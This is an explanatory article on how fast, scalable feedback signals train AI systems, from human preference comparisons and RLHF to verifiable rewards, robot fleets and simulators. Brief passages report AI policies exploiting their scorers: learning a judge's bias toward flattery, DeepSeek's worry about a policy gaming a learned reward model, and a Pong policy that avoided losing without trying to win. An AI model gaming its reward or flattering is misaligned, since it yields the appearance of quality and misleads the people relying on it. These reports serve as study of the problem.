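# Fast and scalable feedback for training AI systems beyond text

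## What a feedback signal is, and what makes one fast and scalable

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI system by trial and error. The system tries a task, a person or a program scores the result, and the training software adjusts the system to make the actions that led to high scores more likely. The score is a feedback signal, which is any information about how well the system did that developers use to change it. For language models, this signal can come from people judging which of two answers is better. Researchers first tried this method on a small scale, and it came into wide use from 2022. For robots, laboratory science and work that lasts months, a comparable signal is often slow, expensive or missing.

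Four terms recur in this field. The policy is the model seen as a rule for choosing the next action, which may be a word, a keystroke or a motor command. An attempt is one try at a task from start to finish (papers also call it a "rollout" or an "episode"). The reward is the number used to score an attempt or a single step of it. A reset returns the task to its starting state so another attempt can begin.

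RL software turns these terms into commands. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes an interface in which the training software calls "reset" to start an attempt and "step" for each action, and gets back an observation, a reward and a flag showing whether the attempt is over. In its example, the word game Wordle, an action is a five-letter guess, the observation marks which letters are right, and the attempt ends when the model finds the word or has used six guesses.

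### From a score to a change in the model

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes the training loop for coding agents in three stages. First, the current model works in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where it can read files, run commands and edit code. The training software then scores the attempt, for example by the share of tests that pass. Finally, the RL algorithm updates the model's parameters using the recorded attempts and their rewards, and the loop repeats.

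The update rests on comparison between attempts. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, had a coding model try each task eight times, with a reward of 1 if the final code passed the tests and 0 if it did not. Their algorithm converts each reward into an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose two of the eight attempts succeed. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then makes the actions in the successes more likely and those in the failures less likely. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. In one of their runs, such groups made up 44.7% of the total in the first pass through the tasks and 51.4% in the last. Even a good scorer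 is therefore of little use on tasks that the current policy always solves or never solves.

### Imitation and practice

The main alternative to learning from scores is imitation. Developers collect examples of people doing the task and train the model to produce the same action in the same situation. Imitation needs no scorer, and most robot policies start out this way.

Imitation alone often doesn't make a robot reliable. The robotics company Physical Intelligence reports that a vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot policy that turns images and an instruction into movements, will fairly easily succeed at a task some of the time, but that getting it to succeed reliably is hard. Recordings of the robot's own attempts would include the mistakes it actually makes, but plain imitation can't use them because the policy would copy those mistakes too. Scoring each attempt lets developers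 separate the behaviour worth copying from the rest.

Practice can also take a policy past its teachers. The project page *Real‑World Reinforcement Learning* argues for robots that begin with human demonstrations and then practise until they surpass human reliability, and *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) has a measured case. Operators marked each attempt by a fleet of robots as a success or a failure, and the training software copied actions only from the successes. Over five tasks, among them folding a T-shirt and packing a phone into its box, the resulting policies succeeded more often than six human teleoperators, by 16.7 percentage points on average. (The people were driving the same robots remotely, which is a good deal harder than using one's own hands.)

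### Five properties of a signal

**Delay** is the time between an action and the score that depends on it. It can be long even when the scoring itself is quick. In 3,699 coding attempts that Du and colleagues timed, the tests took a median of 4 seconds, but the agent worked for 14 minutes on average before they could start. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which uses real robots, coding agents wrote a program that checks from two camera views whether a zip tie has gone through its head. The check takes under 150 milliseconds. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives building a business and winning an election as examples where the result may take months or years.

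**Cost per score** covers everything used to produce a score. For coding agents, the sandboxes that host both the agents' work and the tests are cheap. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) put their cost at 1.7 to 4.0% of the cost of the GPUs that run and train the model. Human judgement costs more. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), comparing two answers took an annotator between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70. Annotators who also check facts take longer. In *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese-language data, they completed about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes. Language models can compare answers for much less. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) put the cost at one to two cents for a pair of answers that one model wrote and another labelled.

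Money is an incomplete measure of what a physical robot's attempts require. *Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026) also recorded the seconds, joint travel (as a stand-in for wear) and calls for human help for every attempt by a small home-built arm. In its first ten-minute session, the arm made 11 attempts and needed human help once. A policy controlled the arm for 434 seconds, 242 of which went to failed attempts.

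**Accuracy** is how well the score matches what the developers meant to measure. Human judgments are noisy, and people often disagree even with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample was small, and the comparisons were more a matter of taste than fact. Some of the noise comes from unclear instructions. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), clearer instructions raised agreement between annotators from 0.63 to 0.75.

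Programs that score work make a different kind of error. Yan and colleagues ran the tests for 500 real software problems on solutions already known to be correct. Fifteen of the solutions got different verdicts under different conditions, 11 of them when the sandbox had no outgoing network access. On two of the problems, an empty answer passed. A scorer failure can also look like bad work. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a project that trained a model to paint watercolours by writing code. When the scorer was unavailable, an attempt got zero, the same score as a bad painting. The developer fixed this by dropping the affected attempts from training.

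**Information about each step** is the property that varies most with the length of the task. A sparse reward comes only at the end of an attempt, often as just success or failure, which leaves the problem of working out which of many actions caused the result (credit assignment). The coding model in *LEGO-RL* got one pass or fail per attempt, and its attempts grew from about 47 turns to 83 during training, so each result covered almost twice as many decisions. Because a failure label doesn't show where the mistake happened, the method in *Learning from Fleet Experience* guesses roughly, searching its successful attempts for situations similar to the last three seconds or so before a failure.

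**Reset and copying** determine how often an attempt can begin and how many can run at once. With software, the training system discards the used sandbox and opens a fresh one from the same stored image. Identical copies also make the comparison within a group fair, since all eight attempts start from the same place. In the physical world, a person or a machine has to put things back. Telrandhe and Sharma chose two tasks that undo each other, putting a cube in a tray and taking it out again, but they initially overlooked the arm's starting position. The policy for placing the cube worked when run alone but failed all five times in the loop, because the arm began each attempt wherever the last one had left it. Sending the arm back to a home position between attempts solved the problem.

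Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a shorter list in November 2025, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced. Karpathy wrote that for an AI system to practise a task, the environment has to be "resettable", so that a new attempt can start; "efficient", so that many attempts are possible; and "rewardable", so that an automated process can reward any attempt. These conditions cover reset, copying, delay and cost fairly well. They leave out the possibility that an automated reward is wrong or carries almost no information about individual steps, and both problems matter a great deal in practice.

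### How many attempts a day

Simple arithmetic connects several of these properties:

attempts scored per day = copies × 86,400 / (seconds to attempt + seconds to reset + seconds to score)

A day has 86,400 seconds. Suppose 1,000 copies of a software task run at the same time, and each takes 300 seconds to attempt, reset and score. They yield 288,000 scored attempts a day. If 96 robots run without a break and need 180 seconds per scored attempt, they yield 46,080 a day.

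The 96 robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* completed 9,834 attempts in one day, working from 10:37 to 18:30 with an hour off for the operators' lunch. A typical cycle took 4.1 minutes, so the formula gives about 9,700 attempts, close to the actual count. The total falls short of 46,080 mostly because the working day was shorter, and the slower cycle accounts for the rest.

The formula also shows where faster scoring would be wasted effort. The coding attempts in *LEGO-RL* took 920 seconds on average from start to finish, of which the tests took 36. At that pace 1,000 copies would produce about 94,000 scored attempts a day, and instant tests would add only 4%. More copies help far more, and for software they are available in very large numbers: one unit of DeepSeek's system, with around 160 machines, serves about 3 million sandboxes a day and has held some 380,000 at once. (A sandbox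 is not quite an attempt. Amazon's system, for one, opens a second sandbox for the tests.)

The formula assumes that no copy waits for another. In a replay of the 96-robot fleet's logs under a rule that every robot must finish before the next round starts, the fleet collected only 33% as many attempts.

Simulated robots reach much higher rates. *CRESSim-Neo* (2026), a simulator for surgical robotics, ran 8,192 copies of a simple pole-balancing task on a single GPU at 2.03 million steps a second. A task that involves pushing a soft body ran at 8,860 steps a second. Assuming, for illustration, that an attempt takes 500 steps, even the slower task allows about 1.5 million attempts a day. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) likewise reports that training that used to take days now takes minutes, though it warns that simulators handle some things badly, including non-rigid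 objects. High speed also doesn't guarantee that a score will hold outside the simulator. Xiao and colleagues asked three coding agents to write programs that push a T-shaped block onto a target. All three succeeded in simulation, but two failed on the real robot.

A drug trial is an extreme case of slow feedback that is hard to scale. A four-year trial produces one overall result for the drug, and nobody can return the patients to their starting state to try a different dose. Patel calls the quality such tasks lack "grindability".

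### Five signals compared

| Signal | Delay | Cost per score | Accuracy | Information about each step | Reset and copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparison of two answers | Seconds to minutes of a person's attention | About $0.10–0.70, more with fact-checking | Noisy; people often reverse close choices | Usually none; one verdict on the whole answer | New answers are easy to generate; the supply of annotators sets the limit |
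| Test suite for code | Seconds, after an attempt of many minutes | Small next to the cost of running the model | High, but tests can be faulty or depend on the setup | Usually one pass or fail at the end | Fresh identical copies, by the hundred thousand |
| Simulated robot | Almost none | A small share of one GPU's time | Exact within the simulator; may fail on the real robot | Can be high, since the program knows every position | Instant reset; thousands of copies per GPU for simple tasks |
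| Real robot | Under a second with an automatic scorer, after an attempt of seconds to minutes | Robot time, wear and human help | Real physics, but cameras and detectors make mistakes | Usually success or failure only | Physical reset each time; one copy per robot |
| Laboratory experiment | Hours to weeks, sometimes longer | Materials, instrument time and staff | A real measurement, with variation between repeats | Usually one measurement at the end | A new sample each time; equipment limits the number in parallel |

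Researchers disagree about what can fill the gaps in this table. Some expect progress to be fastest where a program can automatically verify the result. Others think trained judges, models that score the work of other models, can stand in where no such program exists. A third group is counting on simulators, and a fourth holds that robots and software agents must learn from real trials, even if those are slow or expensive. These groups differ on whether checks and judges stay reliable once a model trains against them, whether developers can make use of a late result before it arrives, and whether skills learned on well-scored tasks carry over to work that has no feedback of its own.

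## Why human preferences improved language models so quickly

Human comparisons are expensive and noisy, yet they did a great deal to make language models follow instructions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) keeps the cost down by having people judge only a limited number of answers. A second model learns to predict their judgements and then scores the answers the language model writes during training.

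### The method, step by step

RLHF starts from a pretrained language model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from a very large body of text. Developers usually fine-tune it first on example answers that people wrote. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the standard formulas for what follows.

The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers then fit a reward model to many such choices. It is typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, r, for each answer. The fitting assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

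P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a large gap gives nearly 100%. Chess ratings work similarly. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimising −log P for each choice. Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would not change the probabilities.

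An RL algorithm then trains the policy to maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from its starting model. It is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the answers the policy generates, where π(y) is the policy's probability of giving answer y and π_ref(y) is the starting model's. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. The penalty keeps the policy's answers varied and close to the kind of answers the reward model learned to score.

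The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

For each prompt, Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. So the ideal result of RLHF is the starting model with its possible answers reweighted to make the high-scoring ones more common. An answer that the starting model would never give keeps a probability of zero, however good it is.

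Rafailov and colleagues also solved this formula for r, which expresses the reward in terms of the policy's probabilities. Z cancels when the rewards of two answers to the same prompt are subtracted, so developers can train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or an RL loop. This method, direct preference optimization (DPO), matched or beat RLHF in tests on summaries and short dialogues with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

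### One comparison with numbers

Suppose a user asks why the sea has tides. Answer A is clear and answer B rambles. The reward model currently gives A a score of 0.5 and B a score of −0.3. The gap is 0.8, so the model predicts a 69% chance, sigmoid(0.8), that a person prefers A.

If the labeller picks A, the loss is −log(0.69) = 0.37, and the training step widens the gap between the scores a little, say to 0.6 against −0.4. The predicted probability that the labeller prefers A then rises to sigmoid(1.0), or 73%. If the labeller had picked B, the loss would have been 1.17, and the push would have been in the opposite direction and more than twice as strong, because the reward model changes more when it gave the labeller's choice a lower probability.

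To see how the policy changes, suppose the starting model gives only these two answers, A 10% of the time and B 90%. With β = 0.5, the gap of 1.0 multiplies the odds of A by exp(1.0/0.5) = 7.4. The odds go from 1:9 to 7.4:9, so A appears 45% of the time. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.2, the multiplier is 148 and A appears 94% of the time.

But if the starting model gave A only once in a million tries, the same multiplier of 148 would raise that to about one in 6,800, so A would still almost never appear. In practice, A would be even rarer than the formula predicts, because a policy has to produce an answer before that answer can be rewarded.

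### From simulated robots to GPT-3

RLHF was initially developed outside text. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained policies to control simulated robots and play Atari games without access to the true reward. Each policy began by acting randomly. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the clip in which better things happened. Each choice typically took 3 to 5 seconds. For a one-legged robot called Hopper, they were told to prefer the clip where its centre moved further to the right and to break ties by height.

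With 700 human comparisons per task, the policies nearly matched ones trained on the true reward across eight robot tasks, though the researchers ran the human version only once per task. Atari was harder. With 5,500 comparisons per game, the policies learned substantially on most of the seven games, but the one for Qbert never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. The method could also teach behaviours that nobody had a formula for, such as repeated backflips, which the Hopper robot learned from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. Five thousand labels cost around $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, not much more than the $25 of computing for a game.

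A year later, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added human demonstrations to the preferences. The resulting policies beat pure imitation in seven of nine games and outplayed humans in two.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied RLHF to a single text task, summarising Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. The researchers collected 64,832 comparisons and then ran RL for a million attempts. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. Part of the gain came from length, since labellers tended to like longer summaries. Correcting for length reduced the preference for the RLHF models by about 5 points, but labellers still preferred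 the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

InstructGPT, from OpenAI, extended the method to almost anything a customer might type. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to label data. They wrote example answers for about 13,000 prompts, and for another 33,000 they ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. Ranking is an efficient way to label, because ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36. The RL stage then ran for 256,000 attempts.

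Labellers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which had 175 billion parameters. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Labellers who had produced none of the training data had about the same preferences, so the model hadn't merely learned the quirks of the labellers who trained it. The RL stage for the largest version used 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (a petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day). Training GPT-3 had taken 3,640, about sixty times as much.

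### What text added

In 2017, simulated robots were already being trained with quick human judgements, easily generated attempts and a learned reward model. They did not start from a pretrained policy, as language models later did, and most of the evidence suggests that this difference mattered most.

Christiano and colleagues had to use a quarter of their robot comparisons on clips of an untrained policy. Enduro, a racing game, was hard because random driving seldom overtakes another car, so there was little good behaviour to reward. Human labels helped there because people gave credit for any progress towards passing. GPT-3, by contrast, already gave good answers some of the time. When the OpenAI researchers asked it about a piece of code, it answered the question in about half of its tries. In the formula above, this means π_ref was already large for good answers.

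Pretraining helped the reward model too. A network not pretrained on English text would need far more than 65,000 comparisons to learn what makes a summary faithful. The largest reward model that Stiennon and colleagues used for training started from a pretrained model. Its training comparisons included no news articles, but on news articles it agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labellers agreed with one another (66.9%).

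Starting from a capable language model probably also reduced the need to collect new labels during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the beginning, training sometimes went wrong. One policy for the tennis game Pong learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, which produced endless rallies. They concluded that people have to keep labelling as the policy changes. Text researchers mostly did not need to do this. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from models that had not yet been through RL. This probably worked because the KL penalty keeps the policy near answers the reward model has already seen. The penalty only makes sense when the starting model is worth staying near, which is not the case for a robot that begins with random movements.

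Text also let one set of labels serve many tasks. Teaching Hopper to backflip required its own comparisons and reward model, which couldn't be reused for Pong. The InstructGPT team trained a single reward model on stories, questions, rewrites and brainstorming together. The resulting policy could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, although the training data was over 96% English and contained little code. The team didn't measure this systematically, so the evidence is promising but tentative.

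Ease of judging was necessary for this rapid improvement, but text had no advantage in speed. Stiennon and colleagues report that their training set of 64,832 summary comparisons took thousands of hours. Even one thousand hours would come to 56 seconds per comparison, many times longer than a choice between two robot clips. The advantage of text was that a labeller could judge a whole attempt. A person can read an entire summary in well under a minute, whereas the game clips showed under two seconds of a much longer run.

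People can also recognise a better answer than they would write themselves, which is one reason preferences can beat imitation. Labellers preferred the RLHF summaries to the human-written ones, so the quality of the human writing did not limit the model. However, the researchers could not afford to spend as many labeller hours on high-quality demonstrations as on comparisons, so it remained open whether comparisons work better for the same amount of labeller time.

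Not all outputs are easy to judge. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives medical assistance as an example where each label may need an expert and careful thought. A contractor who can tell which of two emails is more polite can't tell which of two treatment plans is safer.

Training a language model is cheaper and less risky than training a real robot, though simulated robots have the same advantages. A bad answer in training breaks nothing, and the next attempt needs only a new prompt. The larger summary model still took about 320 GPU-days to train, or 28 GPU-seconds per attempt including the updates. Unlike a simulated robot, a language model does the same task in training as in use. The summaries it writes in training are real summaries, while a backflip learned in simulation may fail on a real robot.

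The remaining explanation is that a reward model lets a few thousand human judgements guide millions of attempts. This describes the Atari work well, but it fits the language models much less well, because their policies made far fewer attempts for each human judgement.

| | Christiano and colleagues, per Atari game | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Random | Pretrained, then fine-tuned on human summaries | Pretrained, then fine-tuned on human answers |
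| Human labels | 5,500 comparisons of two clips | 64,832 comparisons of two summaries | About 33,000 rankings of 4–9 answers |
| Practice in RL | 50 million time steps | 1 million summaries | 256,000 answers |
| Amount judged as a share of practice | 0.55% | Up to 13% | Roughly 50–115% |

In the InstructGPT project, people ranked somewhere between 132,000 and 297,000 answers, and the reward model scored only about as many in a whole RL run. It sped up research by removing the wait for human scoring and by making people's work reusable. The RL stage updated the policy in about 500 batches of 512 answers each, and people would have had to finish scoring each batch before training could continue. The team also used the same reward model to train policies of three sizes, with several variants of the method.

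### Did preference training add ability or draw it out?

If RLHF reweights answers a model could already give, it may have taught language models very little. This idea is called the superficial alignment hypothesis. Its best-known statement, from Zhou and colleagues in 2023, is that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. On this account, preference feedback worked quickly because models had already learned the hard part in pre-training.

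Several facts about InstructGPT are consistent with the view that human feedback mainly changed how the model used knowledge it already had. The extra training took less than 2% of the compute needed to train GPT-3. A well-chosen prompt containing a few examples considerably improved GPT-3's answers without any training. Labellers also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model a hundred times its size. The smaller model could hardly have contained more knowledge, so they must have preferred how it used the knowledge it had. RLHF made the models worse on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, and mixing ordinary pretraining text back into the updates repaired only part of the damage.

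The most careful measurements come from *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied how much information one must add to a model to get good performance on a task, which they defined as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score with access to the model's weights. The program might contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of weight changes. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so they searched for short programs and used the length of the shortest one they found as an upper limit.

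The programs were tiny. The three pretrained models tested began with between 2.6% and 29.6% accuracy on school mathematics problems. For the largest, Olmo3-32B, a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) was enough to reach 72.2%. A direct test of whether adaptation works without pretraining applied the same methods to a 7-billion-parameter model whose weights were still random. The best result was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% after pretraining.

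Pretraining had already made good performance possible, and later training (post-training) made it easy to obtain. The researchers needed about 5 million bits to get the best score from the pretrained 7-billion-parameter model. After post-training, anything beyond 10,000 bits made little difference. Part of this change could be due to the models' post-training data, which included the training problems for the mathematics test.

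The first evidence against the hypothesis comes from the same InstructGPT study. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to a well-prompted GPT-3 of equal size 71% of the time, whereas a good prompt should do nearly as well if preference training only supplied a format. They also preferred it about 73% of the time to a version trained only on human-written answers. The second result is stronger evidence because that version had already been trained on thousands of examples of the right format.

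Other critics point out that performance keeps rising with more data. Raghavendra and colleagues found in 2024 that a few examples do not exhaust the gains on many tasks, although they should if the model already had the ability and only needed to learn the right format. Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept the finding but reply that a model may need little information to reach a high score and much more to reach the highest possible one. Their own results support this. With a program the size of a single image file, the 32-billion-parameter model reached 78.4% in mathematics, and much larger programs barely improved on that score. In another of their models, however, full post-training raised the best mathematics score from 58.4% to 82.8%, which is hard to describe as a change of format.

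There is also evidence that post-training can either add or weaken a model's abilities. *Represented but misread* (2026) cites work by Ackerman and Panickssery in which post-training gave a model the ability to recognise its own writing. Its own experiments found a decline after post-training. The information mostly remained in the model's internal representation of the text, but in some models less of it was available at the point where the model gives its answer, which in practice is a loss of ability.

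On balance, preference feedback worked so fast mostly because it drew out abilities the models already had. That was still valuable, because most of what users want from a product is a good answer nearly every time instead of one time in ten. Much of this evidence concerns post-training as a whole, which includes imitation and automatic checks as well as preferences, so the exact contribution of preferences is uncertain. The hypothesis implies that in other fields, a few tens of thousands of comparisons can make a policy reliable at something it already does occasionally, but are much less likely to teach it something it never does.

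### Models in place of labellers

Once language models could follow written instructions, developers could ask them, instead of people, to compare answers. A developer gives a model two answers and a description of what to prefer, and records its choice. People still decide what counts as better, but they do so once, when they write the description. As before, a reward model learns from the choices, and the policy trains against the reward model. *A Comprehensive Survey on Learning from Rewards for Large Language Models* (Wu, 2025) describes this approach, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), as a way to avoid expensive human annotation.

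The model can also score answers directly during training, without a reward model in between. Facebook Research's *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model* describes a judge that reasons in writing before it gives a score. With a 32-billion-parameter judge, a 1.7-billion-parameter policy followed instructions as well as or better than versions trained by RLHF. The main comparison somewhat favors the method, because the standard reward model had only 8 billion parameters and other language models decided which answers won.

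The researchers also varied the judge. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter judge to score answers from a policy of the same size brought no improvement over prompting that judge without training. The same training raised the 32-billion-parameter judge's accuracy by 10 points and improved the policy. Judges trained on another model's answers did better on their own tests but did not improve the policy. AI feedback seems to work best when the judge is clearly stronger than the policy and has been trained on that policy's own answers. These are small models, and the result may not hold at larger scale. If it does, a lab can cheaply train its small models using its best model as the judge, but it has no stronger judge for training the best model.

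A model's judgements also carry the biases of whoever or whatever it learned from, including a preference for flattery, and a policy trained on those judgements will learn to exploit those biases.

### How many human labels are needed now

Developers can also get more information from each human label, since many comparisons waste a labeller's time. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt asking whether a comment is positive or negative. A choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." gives the reward model almost no information, while a choice between "positive" and "Neutral." shows which classification the labeller thinks is better.

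Their system, developed at Google DeepMind, looks for the second kind of pair. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 answers. The reward model has 100 small additional networks, each making its own prediction, and the software picks the pair of answers on which these predictions vary most. It updates both the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64 choices, so the next questions concern the policy's current behaviour. With fewer than 20,000 choices, a 9-billion-parameter model did as well as one trained with conventional RLHF on 200,000.

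Christiano and colleagues tried both ideas in 2017. They found that choosing clips on which several predictors disagreed made results worse in some tasks, but that labelling throughout training helped. The change since then is partly in engineering. Earlier versions of continuous training tended to improve for a while and then collapse, and the DeepMind team prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every reward signal. The team also tried updating the policy directly from the choices, without a reward model, and could not make it competitive. This weakens the case for DPO, which also has no separate reward model, at least when labels arrive during training.

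The tenfold saving was measured in a simulation, with no human raters. A larger reward model, fitted earlier to real human feedback, made the choices and also decided which policy had won at the end. It imitated some of the randomness of human choice, but not the errors people make when they are tired or misread a question. The team also projects a thousandfold saving, in which a million labels could be as useful as a billion, but that figure is a guess made by extending curves well beyond the data.

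Other groups are also trying to reduce human annotation. In *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026), several reward models vote on each case. The system fills in the label itself where they agree and asks the labeller only where they differ. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reduces annotation by selecting which answers to compare, but warns that its method may amplify the biases of its annotators or judges.

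So much effort to reduce labelling suggests that preference data still matters. Singhal and colleagues call its cost the dominant bottleneck in aligning models with human preferences. Post-training no longer relies on preference data alone, though. Wu dates the rise of rewards based on fixed rules, such as whether a final answer is correct, to the success of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in early 2025. According to Facebook Research, developers have since usually used automatic checks for mathematics and code, and preference-based reward models for work that has no answer key. Leading labs publish little about how much they use each in their newest models. Preferences probably have the most secure role in open-ended writing and conversation, where developers want to measure whether people like the result.

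## The view that progress follows automatic checking

Since 2025, language models have improved especially fast at tasks that a program can grade, such as mathematics problems with known answers and code that comes with tests. Some researchers generalize from this that AI gets good at a task to the extent that a computer can tell good attempts from bad ones. If they are right, the first step in training AI for any new field is to build an automatic check.

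The AI researcher Jason Wei named this rule "verifier's law" in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* in July 2025. Some tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. Wei argues that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and he predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

Wei's idea of verifiability has five parts: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes a few seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the quality of the solution, and the check gives a graded score that can rank many solutions to the same problem. Most AI benchmarks lack this last property because they mark each answer right or wrong, though averaging over many questions makes up for it.

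One problem that has all five properties is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. Google's AlphaEvolve, which worked on this problem, has a language model propose solutions as programs, scores them automatically and builds on the best. A slightly smaller outer hexagon gets a slightly better score, so the system can measure even small improvements. Wei expects AI to solve any solvable problem of this kind within a few years.

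People can also make a task easier to verify. Reading someone else's code to see whether it works is tedious, but running a good set of tests is quick, although someone has to put effort into writing them first.

Andrej Karpathy has similarly argued that ordinary software automates what people can specify, while neural networks automate what people can verify. In a passage quoted by the technology publisher O'Reilly, he says this causes the "jagged" frontier of language models, which do very well at some tasks and badly at others that look no harder.

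### How a pass or fail trains a model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) applies the rule. A program supplies the reward, for example by checking the model's final answer against an answer key or by running tests on its code. The method uses no reward model, and people don't have to compare answers.

A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. It uses the advantage formula given earlier, under which two passes among eight attempts get +1.73 each and the failures −0.58. When rewards are only 0 or 1, the formula becomes simpler. If a share p of the group passes, the average reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which gives

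advantage of a pass = √((1 − p) / p)

advantage of a failure = −√(p / (1 − p))

Rare results change the model most. If only one of eight attempts passes, it gets +2.65. If seven pass, each pass gets only +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65.

The update also limits how much any token's probability can change at once. An older algorithm, PPO, usually trains a second network to predict how well an attempt will go and compares the result with that prediction. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves the memory and computing the second network needs. However, all the tokens in an attempt share one advantage, so if the model makes a mistake halfway through, notices it and still gets the right answer, training rewards the mistake along with the recovery.

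The chance of getting a mixed group, with both passes and failures to compare, depends on how often the policy succeeds:

chance of a mixed group of n attempts = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

| How often the policy passes | Chance that eight attempts include both a pass and a failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 25% | 90% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |

At a 1% pass rate, developers would need about 230 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing even one success. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, likewise report that harder tasks need more attempts during training. (This is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not the podcaster.)

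Before training DeepSeek-R1, the model that made RLVR famous, DeepSeek trained a version called R1-Zero from a pretrained model, with no human examples of reasoning. The reward came from simple rules that checked whether the final answer was correct and whether the work was in the required format. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to over 70%. It also began to write longer solutions and go back over its own steps without being shown how. DeepSeek chose not to use a learned reward model for reasoning because its researchers worried that the policy would learn to exploit it.

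As with preference training, though, R1-Zero started from a model that already had some ability. That model got 15.6% of competition problems right, so GRPO had plenty of groups containing both right and wrong answers.

### Patel's second condition

Wei's properties all concern the check, not whether the attempt takes few resources or can be repeated. Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2026 that this matters just as much, and that a task also has to be "grindable", meaning that developers can run many attempts in parallel, each in an identical copy of the same environment. Coding easily meets this condition, but shopping on a live website does not. It is easy to check whether the right item was ordered, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents trying the same checkout.

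A live site would also make comparisons within a group unfair, because one agent might find the item in stock and another might not.

Patel's test case was computer use, in which an agent operates ordinary software by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Success is often easy to verify, yet Patel thought progress had been much slower than in coding or mathematics. Poor grindability was one explanation, but Patel also pointed out that pretraining data contains much less high-quality visual material than text, and that video quickly fills a model's context. Patel expected much faster progress once AI could build faithful copies of common applications for agents to practise on.

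Half a year later, agents can do short office tasks almost perfectly. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes a test in which agents edited Excel, Word and PowerPoint files in a browser, working only from screenshots. A program with no language model then checked the saved files item by item. Three models scored 98% on the 52 tasks. The firm tried several ways to make the tasks harder but found none that was fair and still separated the best models. Most of the points the leaders lost came from two tasks that required following a drawn line.

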